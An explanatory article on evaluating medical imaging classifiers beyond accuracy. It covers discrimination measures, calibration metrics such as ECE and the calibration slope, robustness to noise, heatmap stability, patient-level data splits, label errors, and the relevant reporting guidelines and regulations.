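# Evaluating medical imaging classifiers beyond accuracy: calibration, robustness to noise and stability of explanations

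## What accuracy leaves out

A medical imaging classifier is a program that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, mammogram, tissue slide or photograph of a mole, and returns a probability for each diagnosis on a fixed list. Many are neural networks, which developers train by adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the known diagnoses for thousands of images. Testers then run the finished program on images that were not used to develop it and compare its outputs with diagnoses that doctors reached by other means, such as a biopsy. The main result reported is usually accuracy or a similar measure, but two classifiers with the same score can still differ considerably in how far a doctor can rely on them.

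A clinician may see a classifier's output in several forms. The classifier first produces a probability, such as 83% for "malignant". A decision threshold turns this into a label. With a threshold of 50%, every image scoring 50% or more is labelled "malignant". Many systems add a saliency map, or heatmap, which colours each region of the image by its estimated contribution to the prediction. A radiologist with a long worklist may need only the label, to read the flagged scans first. A dermatologist deciding whether to cut out a mole needs the probability, and must weigh the chance of cancer against the harm of needless surgery. The heatmap shows the reader where to look and offers a rough check on the prediction. If it highlights a metal marker at the edge of the film, for example, the reader has a reason to distrust the prediction.

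### The usual measures

Most measures start from four counts. True positives (TP) are diseased patients the classifier flags, and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. True negatives (TN) are healthy patients it clears, and false positives (FP) are those it flags.

- Accuracy is the share of all patients with the right label: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN).
- Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN).
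- Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears: TN / (TN + FP).
- Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity.

Plain accuracy is misleading when one group is much larger than the other. *Evaluation metrics in medical imaging AI*, by Kocak, Klontzas and colleagues, puts this problem at the top of its list for classification. Balanced accuracy is meant to correct for it. If five of 1,000 screening mammograms show cancer, a program that always answers "healthy" is 99.5% accurate but finds none of the cancers. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

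Accuracy also depends on the proportion of patients who are ill, even when the classifier stays the same. A classifier with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity is 87.5% accurate on a test set where half the patients are ill, but about 80% accurate in a population where 1% are. The share of flagged patients who are actually ill falls much further, from about 83% to less than 5%.

Unlike these figures, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a chosen threshold. AUROC is the standard measure of discrimination, meaning how well the scores separate patients with a condition from patients without it. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate across all thresholds, and the area under it equals the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing,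 and 1 is perfect separation.

In their June 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues object that AUROC treats all thresholds as equally relevant, whereas doctors work within a narrow range that reflects how serious a missed case or a false alarm would be. When a disease is rare, the large number of healthy patients can also keep AUROC high even though many of the alarms are false. Kocak and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has an AUROC of 0.95 at a prevalence of 5%, but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.58. That curve tracks what share of the flagged patients are really ill.

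### Ten patients, two sets of risks

A deeper limitation is that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The table shows ten invented patients, four with cancer. The last column compresses all the scores towards 50% using the rule new score = 40% + 0.2 × old score.

| Patient | Cancer | Original score | Squeezed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 90% | 58.0% |
| B | yes | 80% | 56.0% |
| C | yes | 70% | 54.0% |
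| D | no | 60% | 52.0% |
| E | yes | 40% | 48.0% |
| F | no | 20% | 44.0% |
| G | no | 16% | 43.2% |
| H | no | 12% | 42.4% |
| I | no | 8% | 41.6% |
| J | no | 4% | 40.8% |

With the original scores and a threshold of 50%, the classifier flags A, B, C and D. It catches three of the four cancers, misses E and raises one false alarm, D. Accuracy is 8/10, sensitivity 3/4, specificity 5/6 and balanced accuracy 79%. AUROC is the share of pairs of one cancer patient and one healthy patient in which the cancer patient has the higher score. Four cancer patients and six healthy ones make 24 pairs, and the cancer patient scores higher in all of them except E against D, so AUROC is 23/24, or 0.96.

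The squeezed scores are in the same order, so AUROC is still 23/24. The rule also happens to leave 50% unchanged, so the same four patients are flagged, and accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy stay the same. However, the average stated risk for patients F to J, none of whom has cancer, rises from 12% to 42%. A doctor who biopsies everyone with a stated risk above 25% would find all four cancers with five biopsies using the original scores, but would biopsy all ten patients using the squeezed scores.

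Ten patients are far too few to judge whether a real classifier's probabilities are right. But in a dataset of any size, a strictly increasing transformation of the scores never changes AUROC. Dividing every score by ten would also leave AUROC at 0.96, even though patient A, who has cancer, would then have a stated risk of 9%.

### Three properties that need their own tests

The last column shows a failure of calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the patients to whom it assigns a risk of 80% have the condition. Poor calibration harms decisions that depend on a risk level. Doctors may order a biopsy for a healthy patient because the predicted risk is too high, or send a patient with cancer home because it is too low. *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection*, a review of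 models for detecting a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, gives the same warning and cites only one study that had checked calibration. In that study, the probabilities agreed well with outcomes at low predicted risk and less well at high risk. That may be tolerable for a tool meant to rule out a tear, because doctors would skip further tests only when the predicted risk is low. Cabitza and colleagues accordingly want calibration checked near the thresholds that matter in practice as well as overall.

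Robustness is how well a classifier maintains its performance when images are of lower quality or come from a different source. Testers assess it through corruption, the controlled degradation of test images with noise, blur or compression, for example. They also look for the effects of distribution shift, a difference between the development data and the data met in use, such as a new scanner or a different population. Noise in a bedside X-ray can hide a collapsed lung from the classifier, which still returns a probability as it would for a clear image, and the display may not show that anything was missed. A systematic review cited in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* found that 80% of algorithms performed worse on external test sets, and that for 24% the loss exceeded 10%.

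An explanation is stable if its heatmap changes little when the image or the model changes in a way that should not matter. Lago and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, call this consistency and list it alongside plausibility (closeness to the region that experts would mark), fidelity (agreement with what the model used) and usefulness (the effect on the reader's performance). If noise too faint to alter the diagnosis moves the hot spot from a lung nodule to a rib, a radiologist who follows the map may search the wrong place, or dismiss a correct alarm because the highlighted area looks normal. Zuluaga, Išgum and Bach Cuadra, in *Trustworthy AI in Medical Image Analysis*, describe the common gradient-based heatmaps as sensitive to changes in the input. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites noise tests on eye images in which small variations substantially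 reduced the stability of SHAP, another popular explanation method.

In *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, Chen, Liu and Cheng (2026) similarly conclude from the literature on Alzheimer's disease that accuracy and AUROC measure discrimination but do not show whether the predicted probabilities are reliable or whether performance is stable across centres and scanners.

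### How often studies report them

In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) reviewed 126 classification papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference, a selective venue for medical image computing. Accuracy appeared in 72.4% of the papers, the area under the curve in 54.5% and balanced accuracy in 8.9%. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, appeared in 3.3% and was the only calibration measure in their tally.

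Clinical journals may do somewhat better. Among the 25 studies in *CT-Based Peritumoral and Perirenal Fat Radiomics in Renal Cell Carcinoma*, ten showed a calibration curve and three reported numerical calibration statistics. None reported them in a form that a later reviewer could pool.

Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues (2025, *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*) scored 325 studies published up to July 2024 against a reporting checklist. Only 13.8% described a robustness or sensitivity analysis, 12.9% described any method for explaining the model, and about 22% carried out external validation, which means testing the unchanged classifier on data from a site or period not used in its development. Reviews in other fields found comparable shares of studies with explanation methods, with 18.8% in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain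 tumor analysis* and 6 of 34 imaging studies in *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity*.

These percentages depend heavily on the checklist. *Deep learning in rib fracture imaging*, a review of 25 studies that used a different checklist, found that 74.6% of the articles passed the item on robustness and 36.0% passed the item on explainability. The raters barely agreed on the explainability item (a kappa of 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Robustness probably had a looser definition in this checklist, because the gap between 13.8% and 74.6% is too wide to be explained by rib fracture researchers being more careful.

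Many studies also provide heatmaps without testing them rigorously. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 dental studies that offered some explanation of their models. Of these, 56 checked whether the explanation fell in a sensible place, mostly by eye. Six compared it formally with marked regions, none tested fidelity, and two validated the classifier externally. The review's breakdown of evaluation methods has no entry for stability. The closest figure for how often studies test stability comes from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026), whose search ran to January 2026. Of 14 mammography studies with explanations, five judged them only by eye, seven measured them on internal data, and two examined them on external data or across datasets, but none tested them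 with readers.

The largest count covers medical machine learning as a whole. For *Show and tell*, a critical review of robustness and uncertainty, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) searched Scopus in April 2024 for machine learning articles published in nine leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023. Of 6,459 articles, 239 (3.7%) mentioned external validation and 17 (0.3%) mentioned uncertainty quantification, meaning any method for stating how uncertain a prediction or performance figure is. One article mentioned both. The share mentioning external validation ranged from 0.9% in the *Journal of Medical Systems* to 21.8% in *Lancet Digital Health*, and 232 of the 239 articles came from the last five years of the period. Marconi and Cabitza conclude that specialist journals should accept only studies that validate externally and give an uncertainty estimate for every performance figure.

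Marconi and Cabitza's percentages are probably too low. Their search matched phrases such as "external validation" in titles, abstracts and keywords, so it missed any study that mentioned this work only in the body. In *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, a review of AI against antimicrobial resistance, external validation appeared in 7.5% of the deep learning abstracts but in 44.4% of the deep learning studies that the reviewers read in full. How often studies assessed calibration depended more on the type of model. Among those read in full, 52.0% of the studies using regression had assessed it, compared with 22.6% of those using ensembles of decision trees. Marconi and Cabitza did not count calibration or separate imaging from other data. Their review is good evidence that authors rarely mention external validation in titles, abstracts or keywords, but weaker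 evidence of how rarely they do it.

### The case against more measures

One objection to adding measures is that each gives a researcher another chance to find a flattering result. Suppose a new classifier is exactly as good as the old one, and a team compares them on ten independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a spurious win. The chance of at least one such win is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but spurious wins are already a problem with a single measure. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated, from accuracy alone, that in 86% of the classification papers there was more than a 5% chance that the top-ranked method was no better than the runner-up. They had to assume how often the competing models were right on the same images, but the conclusion held across a range of assumptions. The median lead was one percentage point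 and the median test set had 500 images, while confirming a lead that small takes at least eight times as many. Only 13% of the papers had run a significance test. Someone who wants better evidence could reasonably ask for larger test sets before asking for more measures.

Another objection is that accuracy on good external data may matter most. A classifier that stays accurate at five unfamiliar hospitals has been tested on real noise and real differences between scanners, which laboratory corruptions only imitate. Marconi and Cabitza give this view some support, because they require external validation to use naturally varied data and don't count artificially altered images. Calibration can also seem unnecessary. *Decision Strategies in AI-Based Ensemble Models in Opportunistic Alzheimer’s Detection* describes experiments by Rajaraman and colleagues on eye and chest images, in which calibrating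 the probabilities improved accuracy at the default threshold of 50%. Once the researchers tuned the threshold, calibrated and uncalibrated outputs performed equally well.

Selective reporting is a valid concern, and the remedy is to choose the measures before the test and publish the results for all of them. Adjusting the threshold does restore the original labels. In the ten-patient example, a cut-off of 45% on the squeezed scores selects the same five patients as a cut-off of 25% on the original scores. But someone has to discover the distortion to set that cut-off, and a patient who asks about her own risk still gets the wrong number.

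External accuracy should rank high among evaluation measures, and Marconi and Cabitza recommend pairing it with calibration and clinical impact. It cannot replace a test of the heatmap, because accuracy and heatmap quality can change independently. Pesapane and colleagues describe a mammography study by Moffett and colleagues in which the highlighted areas still fell on the relevant parts of lesions at external hospitals, even where AUROC had dropped on some tasks. Al-Hammad and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a classifier keeps its accuracy in a new hospital while its predictions come to depend on different image features.

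## Planning the evaluation: data, splits and what guidelines require

Choosing the measures before the test guards against selective reporting, but a team still has many other choices to make, such as how much noise to add and which heatmap method to run. If it makes these choices after seeing results, it can unintentionally bias the conclusion. Recording them beforehand in a dated protocol reduces this risk. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask researchers to state their hypothesis in advance for the same reason. The table lists the main decisions, with entries for an invented classifier for detecting a collapsed lung on bedside chest X-rays.

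| Decision | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Move likely collapsed lungs to the top of the radiologist's worklist, for adults in intensive care |
| Unit of analysis | The patient, represented by the first X-ray of the stay |
| Reference labels | Two chest radiologists who cannot see the classifier's output; a third settles disagreements |
| Data splits | By patient: 60% training, 10% model selection, 10% recalibration, 20% test |
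| Corruptions | Noise, blur and compression, each at five stated severities |
| Attribution method | Grad-CAM, a common way to produce heatmaps, with its settings and software version |
| Pass marks | Sensitivity of at least 90%; expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.05; at most 5 points of sensitivity lost at moderate noise; a minimum heatmap similarity at the same noise level |

The other entries depend on the intended use. For example, the calibration pass mark can be fairly loose for a tool that only sorts a worklist, but should be strict for one used to tell patients their risk.

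The unit of analysis can change the result. If a tumour appears on 10 of the 100 slices in a patient's scan, a classifier that calls every slice healthy is 90% accurate by slice but wrong about the patient.

### Four sets of data

The protocol needs four separate sets because every choice fits the data used to make it slightly better than it fits new data. Developers train the network on the training set, then compare versions of it on the model selection set. They use the recalibration set to fit a function that corrects the chosen version's probabilities. They should use the test set only to measure the finished classifier, not to make any choices about it, including the decision threshold.

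Choosing the version of a network that scores best on a set of images inflates its measured accuracy on those images. Suppose developers compare 20 versions on 200 images, and every version has a true accuracy of 80%. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. If the versions err independently, the best score will be about 85% on average. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller.

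This also explains why recalibration needs its own data. On the selection set, the winning model seems to be right 85% of the time, so a correction fitted there would leave its stated confidence about 5 points too high. Many studies still use only three sets. In the doctoral thesis *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) divided the 112,120 images of a public chest X-ray collection into 89,696 for training, 11,212 for validation and 11,212 for testing, and recalibrated on the validation images. With that many validation images, the overestimate in the example shrinks to about 0.7 points, so using the same set for selection and recalibration would do little harm, though it could do a lot with only a few hundred images.

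In published studies, "validation" can mean either tuning a model or testing it at another hospital. Tejani and colleagues discourage the term and prefer "internal testing" and "external testing".

### Why splits must be by patient

All images of one patient belong in the same set, including neighbouring slices, images of the other eye and follow-up scans. They share anatomy, and often the same lesion and scanner, so a network trained on some of them has an advantage on the rest that it will not have with a new patient. Tejani and colleagues say that sets should generally be separate at the patient level or higher. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, likewise defines test data as sharing no participants with the training data.

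The effect of breaking this rule on accuracy is well known. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, also measured its effect on calibration. They trained four standard image networks on a public collection of 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each with one of three tumour types, under two schemes. Both schemes divided the slices into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. One scheme kept all of a patient's slices in the same part. The other assigned slices individually, with the same number of slices of each tumour type in each part, so 224 of the 233 patients had slices in several parts.

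The table shows the results for the split by patient, then for the split by image. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, here summed over the three tumour types. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score.

| Network | Balanced accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.9% → 98.2% | 0.0321 → 0.0034 | 0.0879 → 0.0224 |
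| MobileNetV2 | 92.5% → 97.1% | 0.0383 → 0.0093 | 0.1047 → 0.0387 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.5% → 96.7% | 0.0320 → 0.0076 | 0.0993 → 0.0379 |
| DenseNet121 | 94.6% → 97.7% | 0.0228 → 0.0040 | 0.0755 → 0.0257 |

Leakage makes both accuracy and calibration look better than they are, and the relative effect on calibration is larger. With the image-level split instead of the split by patient, ResNet50's balanced accuracy rose by 4.3 points, while its ECE fell to about a tenth and its Brier score to about a quarter. This is probably because such a network is very confident about most images. When its training data include other slices from the same patient, it is nearly always right, so its confidence looks justified. ResNet50 misclassified 45 slices under the image-level split and 164 under the split by patient. A team that saw only the image-level ECE of 0.0034 could easily conclude that the network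 needed no recalibration.

The leak came from different slices of the same patient, so removing duplicate images would not have prevented it. Li and Oluwadare compared the pixel content of all 3,064 slices and found no exact copies, and no near-copies between patients among the pairs they screened closely. Other public collections reuse these images, so the leak may already be present before a team starts work. Li and Oluwadare cite an audit of one such collection by Vangala and colleagues, which found that 95.5% of the test images traceable to this dataset shared a patient with the training set.

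The mechanism is less clear. Because the two schemes trained on different slices, Li and Oluwadare ran another experiment with fixed test slices. They added to the training data either other slices from the test patients or slices of the same tumour type from other patients. For ResNet50, the test patients' own slices raised balanced accuracy by 5.9 points in one part of the data (95% interval 2.6 to 10.4) and by 0.2 points in another (−1.3 to 1.5). Only the larger effect remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and adding slices from more of the test patients did not consistently increase the gain. The networks may have learned to recognise the scanner or the tumour's position rather than the patient's identity. This matters little for planning, because the training data would not include a new patient's slices in either case.

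Retraining two of the networks with new data splits and new random initializations gave gaps in balanced accuracy of 3.1 to 4.7 points, close to the original gaps. The calibration figures come only from the original runs. They also describe a single collection, so the direction of the effect is more likely to carry over to other data than its size.

### Intervals that count patients

Overlap between sets is one problem with repeated images, and false precision is another. A hundred slices from one patient carry much less information than one slice from each of a hundred patients, and a formula that treats every slice as independent gives an interval that is too narrow. Li and Oluwadare avoided this with a patient-clustered bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new groups of patients from the same population:

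1. Start with the saved test predictions, grouped by patient.
2. Draw patients at random with replacement until the new sample has as many as the original. Some patients will appear twice or more and others not at all. Li and Oluwadare drew within each tumour type, which keeps the number of patients of each type fixed.
3. Keep every slice of each drawn patient, and count the slices twice if the patient appears twice.
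4. Recalculate the measure, such as ECE. To compare two classifiers, use the same drawn patients for both and record the difference.
5. Repeat many times. Li and Oluwadare used 5,000 draws.
6. Sort the results and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which are the ends of the 95% interval.

For ResNet50's fall in ECE of 0.0287, this gave an interval from 0.0134 to 0.0456. A rough formula shows how much the clustering can matter. If each patient contributes m slices and results for two slices from the same patient have a correlation of r, the effective number of slices is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With about 13 slices per patient and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the brain collection's 3,064 slices would be equivalent to about 440 independent ones, and an interval that accounts for the clustering would be about 2.6 times as wide as one that ignores it.

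The bootstrap keeps the trained network fixed, so it doesn't measure how much results vary when the network is retrained. Measuring that variation requires repeated training runs. Across such runs, the standard deviation of balanced accuracy for the two networks was 0.1 to 0.5 points.

### Rare diseases and small subgroups

A test set with few diseased patients gives an imprecise estimate of sensitivity, whatever the interval method. A test set of 1,000 people with 2% prevalence contains 20 cases. If the classifier finds 16 of them, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 58% to 92%. If it finds four of the five cases in a subgroup, the interval runs from about 38% to 96%, which is compatible with both a useless classifier and an excellent one. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 cases, or more than 12,000 people at 2% prevalence.

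Calibration estimates are least certain in the range where doctors make decisions. Nearly all of the 1,000 people would get a predicted risk close to zero, and perhaps ten would get a risk of about 30%. If three of those ten turn out to be ill, the observed frequency matches the predicted risk, but the interval for the true frequency is roughly 11% to 60%. The overall ECE doesn't reveal this uncertainty because it weights each range by the number of people in it, so it mostly reflects the many healthy people.

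Adding cases from the archive narrows the confidence interval for sensitivity but changes the share of people who are ill. The calibration results then no longer apply to the clinic unless the analyst reweights the cases to match their real frequency. Collins and colleagues ask authors to justify the size of the test set and to report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. Researchers can also name in the protocol the subgroups that are too small to support a conclusion.

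### When the reference labels are wrong

All these calculations assume that the reference diagnosis is right. But doctors disagree about ambiguous images, and many large collections get their labels from software that extracts diagnoses from written reports and sometimes makes mistakes. Tejani and colleagues prefer the term "reference standard" to "ground truth" partly because the label may be uncertain.

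Penso derives what random errors do to a measured accuracy. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong, and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other k − 1 diagnoses. A prediction then counts as correct when it is right and the label is right, or when it is wrong and the label happens to be wrong in the same way. If A is the true accuracy, this gives

measured accuracy = (1 − e) × A + e / (k − 1) × (1 − A).

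If a classifier for seven skin diagnoses has a true accuracy of 91% and 20% of the test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.91 + (0.2 / 6) × 0.09, or about 73%. The classifier's confidence does not depend on the test labels, so if it averages 91%, matching the true accuracy, the classifier appears overconfident by 18 points.

Recalibrating on such labels will make correct probabilities wrong. Penso tested this on about 10,000 skin images, using temperature scaling, the simplest recalibration method. A ResNet-50 trained on clean labels had an ECE of 0.017 on clean test labels before recalibration. Recalibrating on clean labels reduced the ECE to 0.006, but recalibrating on a set with 20% wrong labels raised it to 0.165, about ten times its original value.

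If the error rate is known, the formula can run backwards:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − e / (k − 1)) / (1 − e − e / (k − 1)).

Penso applied this within each range of confidence before recalibrating, which gave an ECE of 0.014 on the skin images. The correction is much less reliable when the error rates are estimated. In a further experiment on chest X-rays, Penso also trained the network on faulty labels and estimated the error rates during training. The correction gave a lower ECE than ordinary temperature scaling when 20% of the labels were wrong (0.056 against 0.116), but a higher one when 5% were wrong (0.129 against 0.057).

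The formula also assumes that all images are equally likely to be mislabelled. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, regard errors that depend on the image as more realistic. A faint shadow is more likely to mislead a doctor than an obvious mass, so the wrong labels are probably concentrated among images the classifier is also unsure about. A single error rate would then overcorrect the clear cases and undercorrect the difficult ones. Label errors can even make a classifier look better than it is. If the same report-reading software labelled both the training and the test images, the network may learn the software's systematic mistakes and be scored as correct when it repeats them.

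The practical defence against labelling errors is to spend expert time on the test set first. Several readers can relabel a random sample of it to estimate the error rate and see where the errors fall. Tejani and colleagues ask for the number and qualifications of the annotators, their instructions and a measure of how far they disagreed. Collins and colleagues also ask whether the people who judged the outcome were blinded.

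### What the guidelines and the law require

Four of the main documents are voluntary guidelines. Three of them, TRIPOD+AI, CLAIM and STARD-AI, cover the reporting of studies. STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). *FUTURE-AI* (2025), by 117 experts from 50 countries, covers the whole life of a medical AI tool. Medical device makers also have to deal with regulators. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* to set out the evidence it would like to see. The European Union has passed a general law, the AI Act, whose Article 15 deals with accuracy and robustness.

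| Document | Subject | Status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting of prediction models | Published April 2024; replaces the 2015 version | None |
| CLAIM | Reporting of imaging AI studies | Updated July 2024 | None |
| STARD-AI | Reporting of diagnostic accuracy studies | Published September 2025 | None |
| *FUTURE-AI* | Development and deployment | Published February 2025 | None |
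| FDA guidance | Applications to market AI devices | Draft, January 2025 | Non-binding, even once final |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Adopted 2024; not yet applicable to medical devices | Binding once it applies |

TRIPOD+AI is the most explicit of the reporting guidelines on calibration. Collins and colleagues list it with discrimination and clinical utility as something to evaluate, recommend a smoothed curve of observed against predicted values, and ask authors to report any recalibration. CLAIM's item on diagnostic performance suggests receiver operating characteristic analysis "and/or" calibration curves, so a paper that reports only an AUROC could satisfy it. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, the 30 practices in *FUTURE-AI* include calibrated uncertainty. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level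 of accuracy" and has makers declare their accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but it doesn't mention calibration.

Robustness gets more attention, though the word covers different things. CLAIM has an item for "robustness or sensitivity analysis", described as testing the model under various assumptions or initial conditions. A team could meet it by retraining from another random starting point, without adding noise to any image. TRIPOD+AI has no item on degraded test images, but it has items on how performance varied between hospitals, if the study examined this, and on how users should handle poor-quality input. FUTURE-AI makes robustness one of its six principles. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies and to perform consistently throughout their life, but it sets no numerical limit.

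Under CLAIM, authors who use explanation methods should describe the method, its parameters and how they validated it in the study. Testing stability would be one way to validate it, but the checklist doesn't mention stability. TRIPOD+AI has no item on heatmaps or other explanation methods, while *FUTURE-AI* lists explainability among its principles. Article 15 does not cover explainability, and the duty to make a system's output interpretable is elsewhere in the Act.

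STARD-AI appears to cover data more thoroughly than calibration, robustness to noise or stability of explanations. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* describes it as emphasizing the dataset's origin, annotation, preprocessing, external evaluation and fairness. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* lists STARD-AI's length as a possible obstacle to using it.

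A high score on a checklist is weak evidence that a classifier is reliable. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of AI that detects disease around dental implants, found that studies met 73.3% of the CLAIM items on average, but none had validated its model externally and only one had justified its sample size. CLAIM was not meant as a scoring system, and Collins and colleagues say that TRIPOD+AI was not meant to measure quality. Neither contains pass marks, so a team has to set its own based on the harm a wrong result would do.

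The FDA's draft matters more in practice than its legal status suggests, because the agency decides which devices reach the US market. It recommends what a maker should submit and covers a device's whole life, from design to maintenance. A separate FDA document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final and covers changes that a maker plans in advance, which could include recalibrating a classifier after launch. The explainability framework by Lago and colleagues also comes from FDA scientists, but it is research and not a requirement.

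In the EU, an AI medical device counts as high-risk if it needs a third-party assessment under medical device law, as most diagnostic software does. The AI Act set 2 August 2027 as the start of the high-risk duties for such products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest. Under either timeline, Article 15 does not yet bind medical device makers as of December 2026. The EU's medical device rules already apply, and they require clinical evidence and risk management.

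## Measuring whether the probabilities are right

TRIPOD+AI recommends that authors evaluate calibration but lets them choose from many measures. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counted 82, and researchers have proposed about ten new ones a year since 2017. Most evaluations need only a few, which differ mainly in which probabilities they check and whether they also measure how well the classifier distinguishes patients with different diagnoses.

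### Three definitions of calibration

Calibration has one definition when a disease is either present or absent. When there are three or more possible diagnoses, the classifier returns a probability for each, and researchers define calibration in three ways.

- Top-label calibration concerns only the confidence, the probability of the predicted diagnosis. When confidence is 80%, the prediction should be right 80% of the time.
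- Class-wise calibration concerns each diagnosis separately. Of the images with a stated 30% probability of melanoma, 30% should show melanoma, whether or not melanoma was the prediction.
- Canonical calibration concerns the whole list. Of the images with the list "30% melanoma, 60% benign mole, 10% other", the three diagnoses should occur in exactly those proportions.

A classifier can pass the top-label and class-wise tests and still fail the canonical one. The example below comes from *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023), which based it on one in *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019). The diagnosis names are invented, and each row covers a sixth of the patients.

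| Stated: melanoma / benign mole / other | True frequencies |
|---|---|
| 10% / 30% / 60% | 20% / 20% / 60% |
| 10% / 60% / 30% | 0% / 70% / 30% |
| 30% / 10% / 60% | 20% / 20% / 60% |
| 30% / 60% / 10% | 40% / 50% / 10% |
| 60% / 10% / 30% | 70% / 0% / 30% |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 50% / 40% / 10% |

Confidence is 60% in every row, and the predicted diagnosis is right 60% of the time on average, so top-label calibration is perfect. Class-wise calibration is perfect too. For example, the two rows with a stated 30% for melanoma have true frequencies of 20% and 40%, which average 30%. But when a doctor reads "30% melanoma", the real risk is 40% if the top diagnosis is a benign mole and 20% if it is "other".

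Canonical calibration is hard to check because every combination of probabilities needs enough cases. With probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, there are 66 possible combinations for three diagnoses and 1,001 for five. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) describes canonical calibration as infeasible to verify with even four or five diagnoses. It also reserves the term "top-label" for a stricter condition, in which confidence must be right for each predicted diagnosis separately. Lane and most others use the looser meaning given above.

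### The reliability diagram, intercept and slope

A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, shows where a classifier's probabilities are wrong. The tester groups the cases by stated probability and plots the observed frequency of the outcome in each group against the group's average probability. A perfectly calibrated classifier gives points on the diagonal, and points below it mean the stated probabilities are too high. Lane recommends placing each point at the group's average probability rather than the middle of its range, because cases are rarely spread evenly within a group. A smoothed curve fitted to the individual cases avoids grouping, though its shape depends on the smoothing method.

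For a disease that is present or absent, two numbers summarize the main kinds of error. Both use log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and come from fitting this model to the test cases:

log-odds of disease = a + b × log-odds of the stated risk.

The calibration slope is b. A slope below 1 means that the stated risks are too extreme. For example, with a slope of 0.5 and a = 0, a stated risk of 95% corresponds to a real risk of about 81%, and a stated risk of 5% to about 19%. A slope above 1 means that the stated risks are too close together, like the squeezed scores of the ten patients earlier. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is fixed at 1. It is positive if the stated risks are too low overall and negative if they are too high.

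Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, calculated the calibration slope and intercept for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, but the stated risks added up to only about 353 cases. The slope was 0.93, so the spread of the stated risks was about right. The intercept was 0.81, which means the real odds of malignancy were about 2.2 times the stated odds. A woman with a stated risk of 10% therefore had a real risk of about 20%.

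### Expected calibration error by hand

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the reliability diagram into one number. In its usual form it measures top-label calibration. The tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and calculates

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

The table applies this to 100 invented cases.

| Confidence | Cases | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
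|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.085, so confidence and accuracy differ by 8.5 percentage points on average. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so it doesn't show that the classifier is overconfident at 0.95 and 0.80 but underconfident at 0.60.

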